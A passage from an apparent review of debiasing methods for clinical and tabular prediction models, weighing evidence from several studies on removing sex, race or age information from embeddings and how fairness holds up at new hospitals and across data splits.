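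They even see a possible advantage in letting a model learn about groups from images. Recorded categories are crude, while a network can learn, on a continuous scale, the aspects of sex or ethnicity that matter for a diagnosis. That might serve nonbinary or mixed-race patients better. They call this picture idealised, and whether real networks learn this way is an open question.

They object to strict invariance but accept that weaker methods, which only keep a model from encoding a group more strongly than necessary, could be useful. This exception matters because most methods used in practice remove only part of the information.

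### What happens at new hospitals

The best evidence for removing at least some of the information comes from testing models on data from hospitals not used in training. Yang and colleagues tested networks trained on MIMIC chest X-rays on five other datasets. Models that were accurate on MIMIC were generally accurate on the other datasets, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness on MIMIC and fairness on the other datasets was 0.98. For pneumothorax and groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair on the other datasets. Five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

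In another example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate when tested on CheXpert patients. On MIMIC, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that testing on CheXpert alone would not have revealed.

Yang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose a model using only data from the home hospital. They kept the models whose AUC was no more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model, and tried eight rules for picking one. They compared each pick with the fairest model at the new hospital, over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, the fairness gap at the new hospital was smaller when they picked the model from which a probe recovered the attribute least well than when they picked the model with the smallest gap at home. Among the training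 methods, adversarial removal did best.

This is a good reason to use the probe's score, at least when a model will be used outside the place where it was trained. The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The reported p-values, as low as about 10⁻¹¹⁷, are too small to come from 42 settings. They presumably come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, which greatly overstates the certainty. The limit on lost accuracy was also generous. If 5% means a proportion of the AUC, a model could fall from 0.85 to about 0.81 and lose 12% of its discrimination above chance.

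The result contradicts Petersen and colleagues less directly than it first seems to. Yang and colleagues chose the least revealing of the models that were still accurate, rather than requiring a model to reveal nothing. They also say that a model should keep using an attribute to the extent that it causes a disease.

### A test from 2026

Parikh and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the 2023 paper, tested the argument on CheXpert and on five datasets about subjects such as income, credit and crime. To make disease rates less equal between men and women in CheXpert, they left out half of the women who had the condition. They compared ordinary models with models that used two kinds of removal, one matching men's and women's embeddings overall and the other matching them within each diagnosis.

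The calibration gap below is the difference between men and women in how far the average predicted risk was from the actual disease rate. Oedema here means fluid in the lungs.

| Finding and method | AUC for finding | Best probe's AUC for sex | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, ordinary model | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, matched overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
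| Oedema, matched within diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary model | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, matched overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, matched within diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On these X-rays, matching the oedema embeddings overall reduced sex recovery by 75%, even with nonlinear probes, and reduced clinical discrimination by about 3%. It also halved the gap in error rates. These results are better than the paper's general argument suggests, but calibration got worse. Recalibrating by sex would fix that, but men and women with the same score would then receive different risk estimates, and using a single threshold could bring back some of the gap in errors.

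The harm was clearest on a Dutch census dataset, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation. The researchers had removed half of the women with such occupations from the data, which left 20% of women and 62% of men in them. Matching the groups overall lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Weak removal left the gap about the same. The contrast with the X-rays fits the earlier evidence that the harm from removal depends on how closely the attribute is correlated with the outcome.

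Matching within each outcome seems better in both settings, though the evidence from outside medicine is questionable. For the income data, the gap in error rates with this method is 0.08 in the summary but between 0.41 and 0.48 in the results for each training run.

Matching within each outcome should also work better than overall matching when disease rates change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on non-medical data in which both groups had the same rate of positive cases, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal rates. With overall matching, the difference in how often the model flagged the two groups grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With matching within each outcome, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. Overall matching depends on the mix of positive and negative cases, which changes between places. Matching within each outcome still works when that mix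 changes, as long as the cases themselves look the same.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods did not remove all the demographic information. They recommend keeping the smallest amount that still allows accurate, robust and fair prediction, and they found that all their ordinary models encoded more than this minimum. Their recommendation is close to what Yang and colleagues' selection rule does in practice. The two groups still disagree about how worrying it is to find an attribute in an embedding, but they disagree much less about what a developer should do next.

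### Whether another split would give the same answer

A removal strength is only useful if it would also have been chosen with slightly different patients. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how unstable the choice can be in a small dataset. The study used tabular data, with eight measurements such as blood glucose and body-mass index for each of 768 women. Its results don't transfer directly to embeddings of scans or notes, though small groups are a problem there too.

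They trained a small network with an adversary that tried to predict whether a patient was under 30, 30 to 50, or over 50. They tried five values of the debiasing strength λ, from 0 to 0.4, and chose 0.2 based on the overall detection rate rather than any measure of fairness, using the same 154 patients they used to report the main results. The detection rate was highest at λ = 0, where the network detected 35 of the 54 diabetic patients, compared with 34 at 0.2 and about 31 from 0.3 upwards. The final model, also trained at 0.2, detected 35, so retraining at the same strength made as much difference as raising the strength from 0 to 0.2.

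Logistic regression detected five of the nine diabetic patients over 50 in the test (56%), and the debiased network detected seven (78%). The network detected one fewer patient under 30 than logistic regression did. The gap in detection rate between the best-served and worst-served age groups therefore grew from 10 to 22 percentage points, even though the group that had been worst served improved.

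Yata and colleagues then repeated the training and testing on five other splits. The gap shrank in three, grew in one and stayed the same in one. On average it fell from 0.328 to 0.303, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 for both models. They conclude that the improvement can't be distinguished from chance, which is probably right. But both models were tested on the same patients in each split, so a better comparison would use the standard deviation of the change in the gap between models, which they don't report.

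The five splits also show that someone relying only on the main test would have tried to help the wrong age group. In the main test, patients over 50 had the lowest detection rate under logistic regression. Averaged over the other splits, they had the highest, at 74%, compared with 45% for patients under 30.

The comparison is also weak because logistic regression is a different kind of model from the debiased network. Some of the changes may come from the network itself rather than from the debiasing. Results by age group for λ = 0 would separate the two effects, but they are missing.

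Repeating the whole selection on several data splits, including the choice of strength, shows whether that choice is stable. If the chosen value moves from 0 to 0.3 and back, the data can't distinguish between those strengths, and there is little reason to choose the stronger one. But repetition doesn't add patients to a small group, so the group's detection rate remains uncertain. If a model's true detection rate is 80%, testing it on nine sick patients gives a 95% margin of error of about ±26 percentage points. Reducing that to ±5 points takes about 250 sick patients in the group. The lung CT test group probably had about 90 patients with cancer, perhaps 35 of them women, so the margin for the detection rate in women would be about ±13 points at any width.
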